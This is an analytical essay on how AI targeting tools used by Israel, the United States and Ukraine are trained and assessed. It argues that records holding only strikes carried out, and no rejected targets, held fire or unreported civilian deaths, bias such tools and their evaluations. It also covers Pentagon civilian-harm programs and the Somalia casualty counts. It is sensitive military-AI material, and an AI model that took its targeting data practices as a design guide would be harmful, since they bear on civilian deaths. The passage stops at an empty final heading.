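The models differ in ways that their almost identical ranking scores don't show. The first model gave patients with unknown outcomes a far better chance of recovery than the experts did. The third matched the experts closely, partly by predicting a poor outcome for nearly everyone, including patients who recovered. Among patients with known outcomes, 68% recovered, and assigning each of them a 68% chance would produce a squared error of about 0.218. Both models that used the experts' judgments had larger errors.

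Decision-tree models showed the same trade-off, so Shen and colleagues think it comes from the labels, not the neural network. One likely reason for the trade-off is unrecorded information, since the models were given only nine facts about each patient. If two patients had identical records and doctors withdrew treatment from the one who was worse off, no single prediction can fit both.

A force could run a similar review of its strikes. Reviewers would see each file as it stood before the strike and estimate what would have happened if the force had waited 30 days. This could identify strikes that every reviewer thought unnecessary and kinds of target on which they disagreed. It could also show whether a tool trained only on strikes rates waiting very differently from experienced people. Elmer and colleagues used 1,032 hours of expert time, or roughly 40 minutes per patient. At that rate,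 reviewing 300 strikes would take about 200 hours.

The review could not show that the experts were right. Elmer and colleagues tested them by including 30 patients who had recovered, with the outcomes hidden, and every estimate for those patients was above 25%. This shows that the experts could recognize patients who would do well, but not whether they were too hopeful about the rest. A force with a log could run a better test by including waits that had gone well and others that had gone badly. Without a log, it would have no known results of waiting to test its reviewers against.

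Reviewers of strikes would probably know less than the doctors did, because doctors regularly see what happens when treatment continues, while an analyst may never learn what happened to the people a force left alone. Loyalty could also affect the reviewers' judgments. Experts at the hospital that had treated the patients gave lower chances of recovery than outsiders did, although the outsiders may simply have been less sure. Nearly all the reviewers of strikes would be insiders because strike files are secret.

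### What US programs recorded

Armed forces have learned from records of the harm they caused. In 2007 the general commanding the NATO-led force in Afghanistan asked for figures on civilian casualties, which nobody was then counting, according to *Defense Department Releases First-Ever Policy on Civilian Harm Mitigation* by InterAction, an alliance of aid groups. InterAction says that civilian deaths from airstrikes fell 70% within two years of changes that drew on such data. That figure does not separate the effect of the data from that of other changes in the war. Morais Figueiredo and Lewis report that nearly half the incidents between 2007 and 2010 came from misidentifying the target.

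An example from Ukraine shows why a log should include facts about the decision. A tracking group that the Ukrainian military set up in 2018 found that certain mortars caused a disproportionate number of civilian casualties, partly because they needed approval from a less senior officer than other artillery did. The military then required approval from a higher level. A record of only weapons and casualties could not have revealed the problem with approvals.

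In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, with 133 actions to complete by September 2025, including a central data platform. In a Department of Defense article about the plan, an official said the lack of a centralized approach "has hurt us". The department's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023) made the wider program official policy. According to the department's Inspector General, the policy directed commands to store information, including lessons learned, on the platform once it was ready.

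Public descriptions of the platform concern harm that US operations caused. The official spoke of reporting such harm, and the DoD Inspector General mentions standardized incident reports and data storage. A system organized around incidents has no obvious place to record a strike that a commander called off, because there was no incident. The platform might have helped correct the label "strike succeeded", but nothing in these descriptions suggests it would have recorded what happened when commanders waited. A classified system might record this without outsiders knowing.

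The program's research center also collected lessons in an existing military database. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Activities of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2025) says the center asked commands for observations on how to protect civilians at different levels of command and how to protect them when information is poor. An officer could have described a canceled strike under either topic, but volunteered accounts cannot show how often canceling a strike worked.

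The program had weaknesses before it was cut. GAO's *Civilian Harm* (2024), an audit for Congress, found that some officials did not know what would count as improvement. Others were unsure how the plan applied to non-kinetic activities such as cyber operations, which a log would have to cover as alternatives to a strike. The Pentagon rejected GAO's advice to set performance measures.

In February 2025 Pentagon and Army officials proposed shrinking or abolishing the program. ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth polled the top commanders and none wanted to eliminate it. Nine accepted a 65% staff cut to keep it running, and two asked to keep all of it. The Pentagon then cut the staff from just under 200 people to about two dozen. Central Command, which runs US operations in the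 Middle East, had said it needed at least nine of its 16 specialists but had one when the war with Iran began.

According to the Pentagon's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), the center's staff fell from about 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of September. The Army stopped funding the data platform after finishing three of five planned test versions, and it halted training for red teams. The DoD Inspector General concluded in May 2026 that the Pentagon had not fully carried out any of the plan's 11 objectives on time.

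In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed restoring the program with 70 full-time staff. In August, ProPublica still described the revival as a possibility. Even if fully restored, the program would record harm, and someone would still have to add a log of decisions not to strike.

### Cost, secrecy and legal exposure

The US program was cheap by military standards. ProPublica puts the center's budget at $7 million a year and civilian-protection work across all commands at about $80 million before the cuts. A log of every nomination would take more resources than incident reports, mainly because drones following people whom a force has decided to spare cannot do other work. Following only a random sample of those people would tie up fewer drones. Software might also do some of the paperwork. In one Army exercise, according to the Department of War, an AI assistant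 cut the time staff needed to check information about civilians by 97%. But staff who have about a minute for each target will not write a useful reason for rejecting it, whatever software they have.

Secrecy is a harder problem. An informant's tip may be the most valuable item in an entry, and a leak could get the informant killed. An enemy who obtained the log would also learn what conditions make a force hold back, and could imitate those conditions. Restricting access protects against both dangers but makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the log. The center's study of lessons from the 2025 US air campaign in Yemen is classified, and Pentagon officials refused the DoD Inspector General access even to the software that tracked progress on the action plan.

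A log could also become legal evidence against the people who keep it. *Mistakes in War* (2024) examines when individuals and states are legally responsible for killing civilians by mistake, and argues that some US errors were predictable results of a system that "does little to learn from its mistakes". An entry showing that an officer considered watching for two more days, decided against it and then hit a family could support a case against him or his government. Officers who fear this may write "imminent threat" in every entry, which would make the field useless for the comparisons between cases that depend on it.

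Keeping the log out of disciplinary proceedings might encourage honesty, but it would deny relatives of the dead the best evidence of why the strike happened. A log entry could also help an officer by showing that he had considered waiting and had a good reason not to wait.

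## What Israeli, American and Ukrainian targeting tools are known to learn from

Israel, the United States and Ukraine all use targeting tools that learn from data, but the public knows different things about each. A study of the 2021 Gaza war found that Israel had not kept its rejected target nominations. Sources on the American system describe how people label its images, but not whether strike results ever reach its models. A Ukrainian minister has said that recorded strikes help train AI.

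Most of these tools learn to recognize objects or people and do not predict how a strike will turn out. That supports the more relaxed view described earlier, although much of the evidence comes from governments, suppliers and anonymous officers.

### Israel's missing rejections

The Israeli finding comes from *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021), published by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA). JINSA sent retired US officers to Israel to study that May's 11-day war with Hamas, the armed group that ran Gaza. The officers learned that the Israeli army had spent several years collecting billions of pieces of intelligence from drones, aircraft and sensors along the border. Machine learning then picked out patterns typical of command posts and rocket launchers, and analysts reviewed the possible targets.

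The officers noted that the army had no data to teach its algorithms "what is not a target", because nobody had kept the intelligence that analysts examined and then rejected.

This passage is only two sentences long and names neither a system nor an informant. It is still fairly credible, since the rest of the study praises the army's conduct and technology, and there was no obvious reason to invent a weakness. The passage describes the problem as one met "thus far", so the army may have started saving rejections later.

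Developers who have no records of rejected nominations can still use ordinary houses as negative examples. But a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) can easily tell ordinary houses from rocket stores, whereas most of the cases analysts rejected were hard to judge.

Suppose a district has 100 rocket stores, 300 warehouses with similar locked doors and night deliveries, and 9,600 other buildings. A classifier trained on rocket stores and ordinary houses flags 90 of the rocket stores, 180 of the warehouses and 10 of the other buildings. Only 90 of the 280 flagged buildings, or 32%, are rocket stores, even though the classifier wrongly flagged just 190 of the 9,900 harmless buildings, or 1.9%.

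Over the years, analysts would have examined and rejected many of those warehouses. If their files had survived and the classifier had learned from them to flag only 30 warehouses, it would flag 130 buildings in all, and 69% would be rocket stores. Without the files, analysts have to reject the same kind of warehouse again and again. Doing this carefully takes time, and when analysts are rushed, some warehouses get bombed.

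JINSA also describes a "virtuous cycle" in which the algorithms became better at finding targets as they learned from existing data. During the war, aircraft, drones and tanks recorded how Hamas reacted to Israeli operations. The army used this information to find several hundred new targets within days, which JINSA says could once have taken a year. JINSA does not say that anyone trained the algorithms on the results of strikes, so neither process is clearly a retraining loop. But the army was collecting data on how fighters behave under attack, and it would have seen different behavior if it had not attacked.

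### Gospel and Lavender

Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and is one of two Israeli systems that became known by name during the war that began in October 2023. In a statement on its website that November, the Israeli army said it wanted Gospel's recommendations to completely match the identifications a person would make.

This suggests that Gospel's training label is the analyst's own judgment. Such a label avoids the selective-labels problem only if someone also records the analysts' rejections, and according to JINSA, the army had not been doing so. How Gospel's developers dealt with this is not public.

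In April 2024 the magazine +972 published accounts of Lavender from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely that person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members. Developers had trained it on information about known operatives, and it searched for others who resembled them.

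The label was therefore "known operative", which does not depend on a strike. The label could still be wrong. One source said the training data also included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A model trained with these employees labelled as operatives would tend to give other civil servants high scores.

The IDF rejects this account. It denies using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist and has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. Everything public about how Lavender was trained therefore comes from the anonymous testimony of several people.

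If the officers are right, Lavender's developers had a list of confirmed members and a much larger population whose status nobody knew. Statisticians have a method for this situation, which works if the list is a random sample of all members. In that case

P(listed | X) = c × P(member | X),

where X is again the recorded facts and c is the share of all members who are on the list. Suppose c is 25%, and 4% of people with certain recorded facts are on the list. Then 4/25, or 16%, of people with those facts are members.

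But intelligence agencies do not discover members at random. If they have found half of the members who use their phones in a particular way, the true share of members among people who use their phones that way is 8%, but if they have found one in twenty, it is 80%. The agencies cannot tell from the list which is right. This is another form of selective labels, and it arises long before anyone orders a strike.

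According to the officers, the army approved Lavender's use after checking a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and finding that about 90% were linked to Hamas. If that rate held for all 37,000 people marked, around 3,700 would have been marked by mistake. The check could not show how many members Lavender had missed, or whether killing a member would achieve more than watching him.

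A check like this produces some of the data that JINSA found missing. If analysts looked at 500 names and rejected 10%, they would have 50 examples of people who resembled militants but were not. Those would be more useful for training than 50 people picked at random from the population.

### SKYNET, an earlier American example

In 2015 The Intercept published leaked slides about SKYNET, a program of the US National Security Agency that searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. Its developers knew of only seven couriers. For contrast they used 100,000 randomly chosen phone users, assuming that hardly any were couriers.

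When the program was set to find half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of other people. The records covered about 55 million phones, so that rate would produce 99,000 false alarms. A refined version reduced the rate to 0.008%, which would still produce 4,400 false alarms.

One of SKYNET's highest scores went to an Al Jazeera bureau chief, whose work involved meeting militants. A random sample of phone users contains very few journalists who travel like couriers, so a model trained on such a sample has little chance to learn to tell them from couriers. The slides are good evidence of how the agency tested its method, but they don't show that US forces attacked anyone because of a score.

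### What Maven's models learn

The Maven Smart System, which US forces used in the war with Iran, combines several kinds of software that learn from different data. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. It draws on public demonstrations, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson and unpublished documents from Palantir, Maven's main software supplier. These sources contain more detail about what users see than about how developers train the models.

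One part of Maven finds objects in satellite images and drone video and draws a yellow box around each possible target. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has produced these image models, says they "rely heavily on robust data labeling". Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, told reporters that a person identifies the object and so informs the model (Defense One, 2024). The agency later hired a startup, Enabled Intelligence, to label data for up to seven years (Breaking Defense, *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract*).

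These image models learn from labels such as "truck", which don't require strike records. Missing rejections also harm them less than a tool that scores people, because they usually treat everything outside the outlined objects as background. One labeled picture of a launcher in a town therefore also supplies examples of roofs, cars and trees that are not launchers.

Analysts then check Maven's detections. If developers train Maven on the analysts' corrections, they have a steady supply of rejected detections, which Israel lacked. CSIS confirms that people validate the labels but does not say whether developers train on the corrections.

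Training on them would introduce a different selection problem. Suppose a video contains 100 launchers, and the software boxes 70 of them along with 20 water trucks. Analysts delete the boxes around the trucks, but the other 30 launchers get no label unless somebody watches the whole video. The next model therefore learns to ignore water trucks but not to find the launchers that the software missed. These selective labels would lead to too few nominations.

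Another part of Maven recommends how to attack. Once a user has chosen a target, an algorithm can propose and rank the aircraft or other weapons available. In public demonstrations, users compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Software can calculate all three without records of past strikes, and it is not publicly known whether this algorithm has learned from anything else.

Every option in such a ranking is a way to attack. This fits Talbert's worry about alternatives that never appear on the screen, but here they are missing because the tool is designed to rank aircraft for a strike. Better training data would not add an option such as waiting two days.

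Maven holds most of what a retraining loop would need. A user can pick a target, order the strike and watch its effects in the same system. The Stack's *Palantir says AI means Pentagon can use 20 people instead of 2000*, citing research from Georgetown University, reports that Maven can also store battle damage assessments. Developers could therefore train a model on which strikes worked, but no public source shows that they have.

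The same article says that US commanders want units to make 1,000 decisions an hour, which it defines as "choosing and dismissing targets". If officers dismiss targets inside the software, the software could save every dismissal automatically. The Americans would then avoid the Israeli gap with almost no extra work, though officers who dismiss a target in seconds would probably not record why.

Maven also uses large language models, which at first came from the AI company Anthropic. They can look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. CSIS notes that such models learn from web text, books and code, so they didn't need training on strike records. They may still have picked up a milder version of the same bias, since people write more about battles than about canceled attacks.

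Strike records can also influence a language model's answers without any retraining. If an officer asks it for options and it first reads 50 stored damage assessments, its answer will be based on 50 cases in which somebody chose to strike. There is no public information on whether anyone uses Maven this way, but doing so would introduce the bias described earlier even if the model's training had nothing to do with war.

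### Palantir's "corpus of truth"

On a 2024 earnings call reported by The Stack, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said that some models suit some places and not others. He then asked how to connect "that" with a customer's "corpus of truth", so as to know "who dies and who doesn't" when the software is used to kill. His remark might seem to show that deaths do feed back into the system.

In this remark, Karp did not say that Palantir trains models on the results of strikes. He had just been talking about choosing between models, so "that" most naturally means whatever a model produces. On that reading, he was asking how to check a model's output against data the customer trusts before anyone is killed. "Who dies" could refer to recorded results, but he was posing a question to investors, which is poor evidence of how engineers train models.

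### Ukraine's labeled video

Ukraine has disclosed the most about its training data. In March 2026 its government allowed domestic companies and foreign partners to train models on video from the front. The Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world* describes millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. Partners use these frames on a government platform without direct access to the sensitive databases.

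The collection has 5 million frames, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Most come from DELTA, the software Ukrainian forces use to track the battlefield. A dedicated team continuously annotates new video, according to the ministry's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly* (2025).

As with Maven, people label what is in the picture. The ministry lists the kinds of target as tanks, artillery, air defense systems, infantry and aircraft such as drones. It mentions no category for civilians, ambulances or surrendering soldiers, although its list may be incomplete.

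That matters most for infantry. Some of the footage shows soldiers jumping aside or drivers swerving as a drone attacks them, according to UNITED24 Media. The law of war forbids attacking a soldier who has clearly surrendered, for example by raising his hands. If annotators label him only as "infantry", a model learns to detect him but not to distinguish him from soldiers who may lawfully be attacked.

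In one use the ministry describes, an operator picks the target and the drone steers itself only for the last part of the flight, so a person has had a chance to see the raised hands. In another, an unmanned system enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". Little then separates recognizing a target from choosing to attack it, and someone could be killed because the category is missing.

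The ministry reports that its system detects 70% of all enemy targets. To calculate this figure, someone must have identified the targets the system missed in at least some test footage. Most armed forces reveal less than this. But the figure does not include false alarms, so a system that found 70 of 100 tanks would score 70% whether it also flagged three tractors or 3,000.

The labels also vary in quality. Developers told Euromaidan Press for *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that battlefield data is often inconsistent. One, who builds drones for Ukraine's National Guard, considered the quality of the data and labels far more important than that of the model.

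Drones film where commanders send them, so these models learn mostly from the front line, where few civilians remain. Other countries may use the models elsewhere, and a model trained on little footage of crowded streets may perform badly over them. Britain signed an agreement on access to the data in August 2026 and is considering using it for "decision support and target identification functions", according to Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*. Enabled Intelligence, which labels images for the US government, also offers more than half a million hours of Ukrainian drone footage. Hubina, in *Over half a million hours of drone footage*, says the company's labels cover flying objects, types of vehicle and activity on the ground.

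### Verified hits as training data

Ukraine also records the results of its strikes on a larger scale than any other country has disclosed. Under a scheme called ePoints, drone units earn points for hits confirmed on video and spend them on drones and other equipment. About 95% of drone units had joined by spring 2026, according to *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026).

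That article also reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind the scheme, said the verified strikes form a data set in DELTA that partners use to train AI models. This is the clearest public evidence from any of the three countries that strike records are used as training data. Fedorov did not say what the models learn to predict. The strikes may only supply pictures for learning to spot tanks, but if the models learn which attacks work, how a hit gets into the data matters a great deal.

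A claim needs at least two videos to be entered, and analysts in Kyiv check each one, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game, with points and prizes*. One video usually comes from the attacking drone and the other from a second drone watching from a distance. A crew member told NV that one of the two is often missing. A soldier from another unit said his crews fly 10 or even 15 kilometers behind enemy lines, where they cannot confirm their hits, so those missions earn no points.

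The record therefore omits some successful strikes, especially those far from the front. Suppose crews make 100 attacks near the front and 100 far behind it, and 50 succeed in each place. If analysts can confirm 45 of the successes near the front and 10 of the distant ones, a model trained on the record would estimate success rates of 45% and 10%, although the true rate in both places is 50%.

Crews also have little reason to submit a miss. If the data set contains only confirmed hits, a model can learn what a successful attack looks like but not how often attacks fail. *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026) reports that a newer DELTA module, Mission Control, has replaced two paper forms and now records how units use their drones and with what results. If those records include missions that hit nothing, Ukraine also has data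 on failed attacks.

The rewards can distort the record in another way. A soldier complained in the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* that units argued over who had made a hit and sometimes attacked vehicles that were already disabled. Videos of those second attacks show real hits, so a model would count them as successes although they achieved little.

Confirmed hits nearly doubled from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June, but a larger record does not correct any of these distortions.

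Ukraine may have better evidence in its unlabeled video. OCHI, a system that once only showed commanders the feeds from nearby drone crews side by side, now stores the footage. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told ThePrint that models could use it to learn tactics and assess how well weapons work. The archive should also contain flights in which a crew watched somebody and did not attack. Researchers could see what happened next until the drone left, but they would have to find out whether the crew chose not to attack or had run out of drones.

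### What a capture is worth

Captures earn many more points than kills. An analyst in Kyiv told the BBC in 2025 that a capture was worth ten times as much as a kill. The Lieber Institute's *Gamifying War* (2026), by a US Army law professor, lists 8 points for wounding a soldier, 12 for killing one and 120 for capturing one with the help of a drone. Loughborough University's *How warfare has been 'gamified' in Ukraine* gives the same ratio.

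The official values are secret, so these figures come from press reports and public remarks. The values change often. The reward for a kill rose from 2 points to 6 by mid-2025, and officials doubled it that autumn. On December 4, 2026, the ministry announced that some units would earn five times the usual points for shooting down jet-powered attack drones (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*).

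A reward of 120 points for capturing a soldier can make an attempt worthwhile even if it will probably fail. A crew with a 60% chance of killing him for 12 points would earn 7.2 points on average. Trying to capture him would earn more on average if it works more than 6% of the time.

This is a rare case of a force putting a number on an alternative to killing. But officials chose the number, and it does not measure what captures achieve. The analyst explained it by the value of prisoners in future exchanges. A separate system of cash bonuses implies a different ratio, with a capture worth less than seven kills. A group that takes a prisoner shares 100,000 hryvnias (about $2,225), while a confirmed kill at close quarters brings 15,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine offers cash rewards for capturing Russian soldiers and close-combat kills*.

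Petrov notes in *Brave1 details evolving "ePoints" systems for decentralised procurement* that the scheme also rewards some work that involves no attack, such as delivering supplies by unmanned vehicle. No published value rewards holding fire. A crew that calls off an attack because the figure in the field might be a farmer gets zero points, just as Wei's lender gets zero for refusing a loan. If developers used points as the label, their model would learn that restraint earns nothing unless it ends in a capture.

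Researchers could nonetheless use changes in the point values as an instrument of the kind that Chen and colleagues use. Fedorov told the BBC that when officials change the values, "we can see how motivation changes". A new value can lead crews to attack soldiers they would have left alone the week before, although nothing about those soldiers is different.

The autumn 2025 increase would be a poor test, because officials raised the points after Russia began sending small groups of infantry forward, so the targets had changed too. A change made for administrative reasons would be a better test. Researchers would also need to know which soldiers the crews had seen but not attacked, and the public descriptions of the data don't mention a record of this.

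### Which gaps each system has

In the table, "known" means that a source reports the gap or that the gap follows from logic, "likely" means that it is inferred from how the system works, and "not known" means that public evidence doesn't show whether it exists. Every system lacks the unobservable comparison, but this doesn't affect labels such as "truck" or "known operative".

| System and label | Missing rejections | Unlogged alternatives | Unobservable comparison | Do strike results return as training data? |
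|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli tools in 2021: target or not | Known | Likely | Known, harmless to the label | Not known |
| Gospel: the analyst's identification | Likely in data from before 2021 | Likely | Known, harmless to the label | Not known |
| Lavender: known operative (disputed by the IDF) | Likely in data from before 2021 | Likely | Known, harmless to the label | Not known |
| SKYNET: known courier | Likely | Not known | Known, harmless to the label | Not known |
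| Maven's image models: type of object | Not known | Not known | Known, harmless to the label | Not known |
| Maven's ranking of weapons: label not public | Not known | Likely | Known | Not known |
| Ukraine's image models: type of target | Not known | Not known | Known, harmless to the label | Yes, at least as pictures |
| Ukraine's points data: verified hit | Likely | Likely, except for captures | Known | Yes, according to Fedorov, for purposes he did not specify |

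## What assessments of AI-assisted strikes measure

A force can judge a targeting tool by its results even if outsiders don't know what data the tool was trained on. The usual evidence comes only from strikes that took place: the number of targets hit, the share that were valid and the number of civilians killed. If 95 of 100 strikes hit real militants, the tool's accuracy is recorded as 95%, whether waiting would have been better in five of the 100 cases or in all of them.

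Accuracy can also rise without any improvement in judgment. Suppose a force strikes 100 disputed targets and gets 80 right. A tool then adds 900 easy targets, such as known military barracks, and the force gets all of them right. Accuracy rises from 80% to 98%, but the force has made the same 20 mistakes, and nobody has checked whether destroying the barracks achieved anything.

### How the US military checks a strike

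After a strike, analysts use video, satellite images and other intelligence to estimate what the weapon did. Under US doctrine, they consider the physical damage, then whether the target can still do its job, and then how its loss affects the larger system it belonged to, such as an air defense network. In the last step, they come closest to judging whether the strike was worthwhile. But a network that is weaker after a strike might have weakened anyway, for example because its crews were already moving their radars.

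Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' mid-2026 panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War* that assessors ask whether the force hit its intended target and, if not, why. Ideally they do not belong to the unit that carried out the strike.

The military assesses reports of civilian deaths separately. Congress ordered an independent study of that process, and McNerney, Tarini and colleagues carried it out for the RAND Corporation, a research organization, in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (2022). They interviewed more than 80 people and examined the military's own assessments and investigation files. They found that special teams had helped ensure that every report of a civilian casualty was assessed. Such teams cannot, however, assess a death that nobody reports.

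The researchers concluded that civilian harm is inherently hard to detect in air campaigns, particularly when strikes hit buildings. Intelligence staff concentrate on the enemy, which leaves them fewer resources for understanding where civilians are. Records were sometimes incomplete, and units could not always reconstruct what had happened. Officials also dismissed reports of civilian harm without consulting outside sources enough, and demanded stronger proof than their stated standard required.

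Outside reports accounted for 58% of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified between 2015 and 2017, according to a 2018 military review that McNerney and colleagues cite. Even with those reports, the Pentagon's total may be too low, because it leaves out the casualties in any true report that officials rejected.

Unrecorded deaths inflate the recorded success rate of strikes and can distort comparisons between tools. A tool used in a remote desert, where few people can report deaths, may look safer than an equally good one used over a city where most people have phones.

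The study also found that officers involved in a harmful strike often never saw the results of the investigation. Commanders can in principle learn from experience that isn't recorded in any database, but only if someone tells them what their strikes did.

### Counting the dead in Somalia

The gap between official and outside counts is especially wide in Somalia, where US forces have attacked the armed group al-Shabaab for almost two decades. *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (The Intercept, 2020) reports that the monitoring group Airwars estimated between 71 and 139 civilian deaths since 2007, while US Africa Command acknowledged two. Somaliland Current's repost of the article describes internal documents in which the command tracked seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The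 command acknowledged no civilian casualties for that year.

Amnesty International investigated five strikes near the capital and found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths, as The Nation's *Death From Above* reports. Africa Command had repeatedly said its airstrikes killed no civilians.

A later tally in Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 deaths, compared with five that US forces had confirmed. The tally includes an incident only if there is an admission of responsibility or reports from at least two credible sources, along with evidence of nearby military action. It contains 37 incidents. Counting every local allegation would raise the totals to 99 incidents and 244 to 407 deaths, but local reports can also be wrong, so the higher totals are not necessarily more accurate.

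*US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025. By December 3, 2026, the command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia that year. Anyone assessing the outcomes of those strikes must rely on other sources.

In a report required by Congress, the Pentagon acknowledged killing more than 140 civilians in two attacks in Yemen in 2025, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Because two strikes can kill that many people, an average over a whole campaign may depend heavily on whether assessors judged a few strikes correctly.

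### Civilian deaths before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published a study comparing the two years before Maven's image-recognition software arrived in Somalia with the two years after. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), relying on the journalist Katrina Manson, dates the software's introduction at Baledogle Airbase to December 2017. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the full Intercept article, gives the study's figures, and the deaths per strike and the changes are calculated from them.

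| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times as many |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times as many |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | Up 32% |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | Up by about half |

At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for most of the additional deaths (35 of 54), and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

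The change in risk per strike is also less certain than it looks. Based on the rounded figures, about nine of the first 64 strikes and 32 of the next 153 harmed civilians. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap that large would appear by chance more than one time in five.

The Intercept does not attribute the whole increase to Maven and lists other changes from about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived in 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. His administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also used private contractors more.

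The number of US strikes in Somalia has varied more with the president than with the software available. Common Dreams quotes figures of 48 strikes in Barack Obama's eight years, 63 in 2019 alone under Donald Trump, and 51 in Joe Biden's four years. The US military still had Maven under Biden, but strikes averaged only about 13 a year.

Looser rules could even have hidden an improvement, and the counts cannot show whether they did. Deaths per strike rose by 32%. If the rules alone would have raised them by 65%, Maven or something else must have cut them by a fifth. If the rules alone would have raised them by only 10%, something else must have raised them by a further 20%.

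*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi 2026, the version published by The Intercept) concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair answer to advocates who say it did. But a before-and-after comparison was unlikely to detect a modest benefit, especially as the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but its quoted statement contains no figures.

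A better study would compare Somalia with a place that loosened its rules at the same time but did not receive Maven. It could also compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules. Either comparison would help separate the effects of the software from those of the policy, but both would still include only strikes and omit cases in which a commander saw children in Maven's video and held fire.

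Maven can also lead to an attack that would not otherwise have happened. In Shabibi's account of the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

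If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the strike was a mistake. Without the detection, the three men would probably have driven home. The detection would count as correct in a test of Maven's image models, and a strike record based on the military's finding would show no harm to civilians.

### Targets hit in Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, which takes the second figure from US Central Command. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 13,000 as the total after one month. After the first day, US forces therefore struck an average of roughly 325 targets a day if the total took 38 days, or about 400 if it took a month.

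Klare (2026) recounts in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that officials told reporters Maven had identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons. Some of AI's effects had little to do with the number of targets. An Air Force general cited by the Washington Institute said that AI had made crews safer by cutting the time needed to get intelligence into cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

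Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that the United States met its military objectives in under 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. By July he had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Yet in late November, according to O'Connor, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Arquilla (2026) concludes in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power had failed again, even with help from AI.

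Steven Feldstein, a former US diplomat at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Newsweek that forces use these systems mainly to produce as many potentially valuable targets as possible. The systems do not address whether more strikes bring victory, and he thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, asked at the Council on Foreign Relations panel what 1,000 targets a day were meant to achieve, and suggested that ten might be enough if they were the right ones.

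Neither the number of targets nor the state of the war shows whether striking was the better choice. If US forces had struck less, Iran might have done more damage, or the two sides might have reached a settlement. Feldstein's criticism is stronger as an objection to measuring success by the number of targets than as evidence that AI made the outcome worse, because political aims, Iranian tactics and the decision to go to war also affected the outcome.

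Even the share of strikes that hit valid targets is unknown. Feldstein told the panel that the error rate in Iran was either classified or had never been calculated. For comparison, he mentioned an error rate of about 10% for strikes in Gaza that used Gospel and Lavender. A similar figure in the Israeli officers' testimony came from checking a sample of people whom Lavender had marked. That check did not measure how often strikes went wrong, and it did not cover the buildings Gospel had marked.

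Joint campaigns make errors harder to trace. The panel's moderator recalled that Cooper had attributed at least a dozen reported incidents of civilian harm in Iran to weapons fired by partner forces. Cooper may be right, but McNerney and colleagues had found that the US military does not always know what harm its partners cause. If the partner does not investigate either, neither force will have a record of the strike's outcome.

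### The Minab school strike

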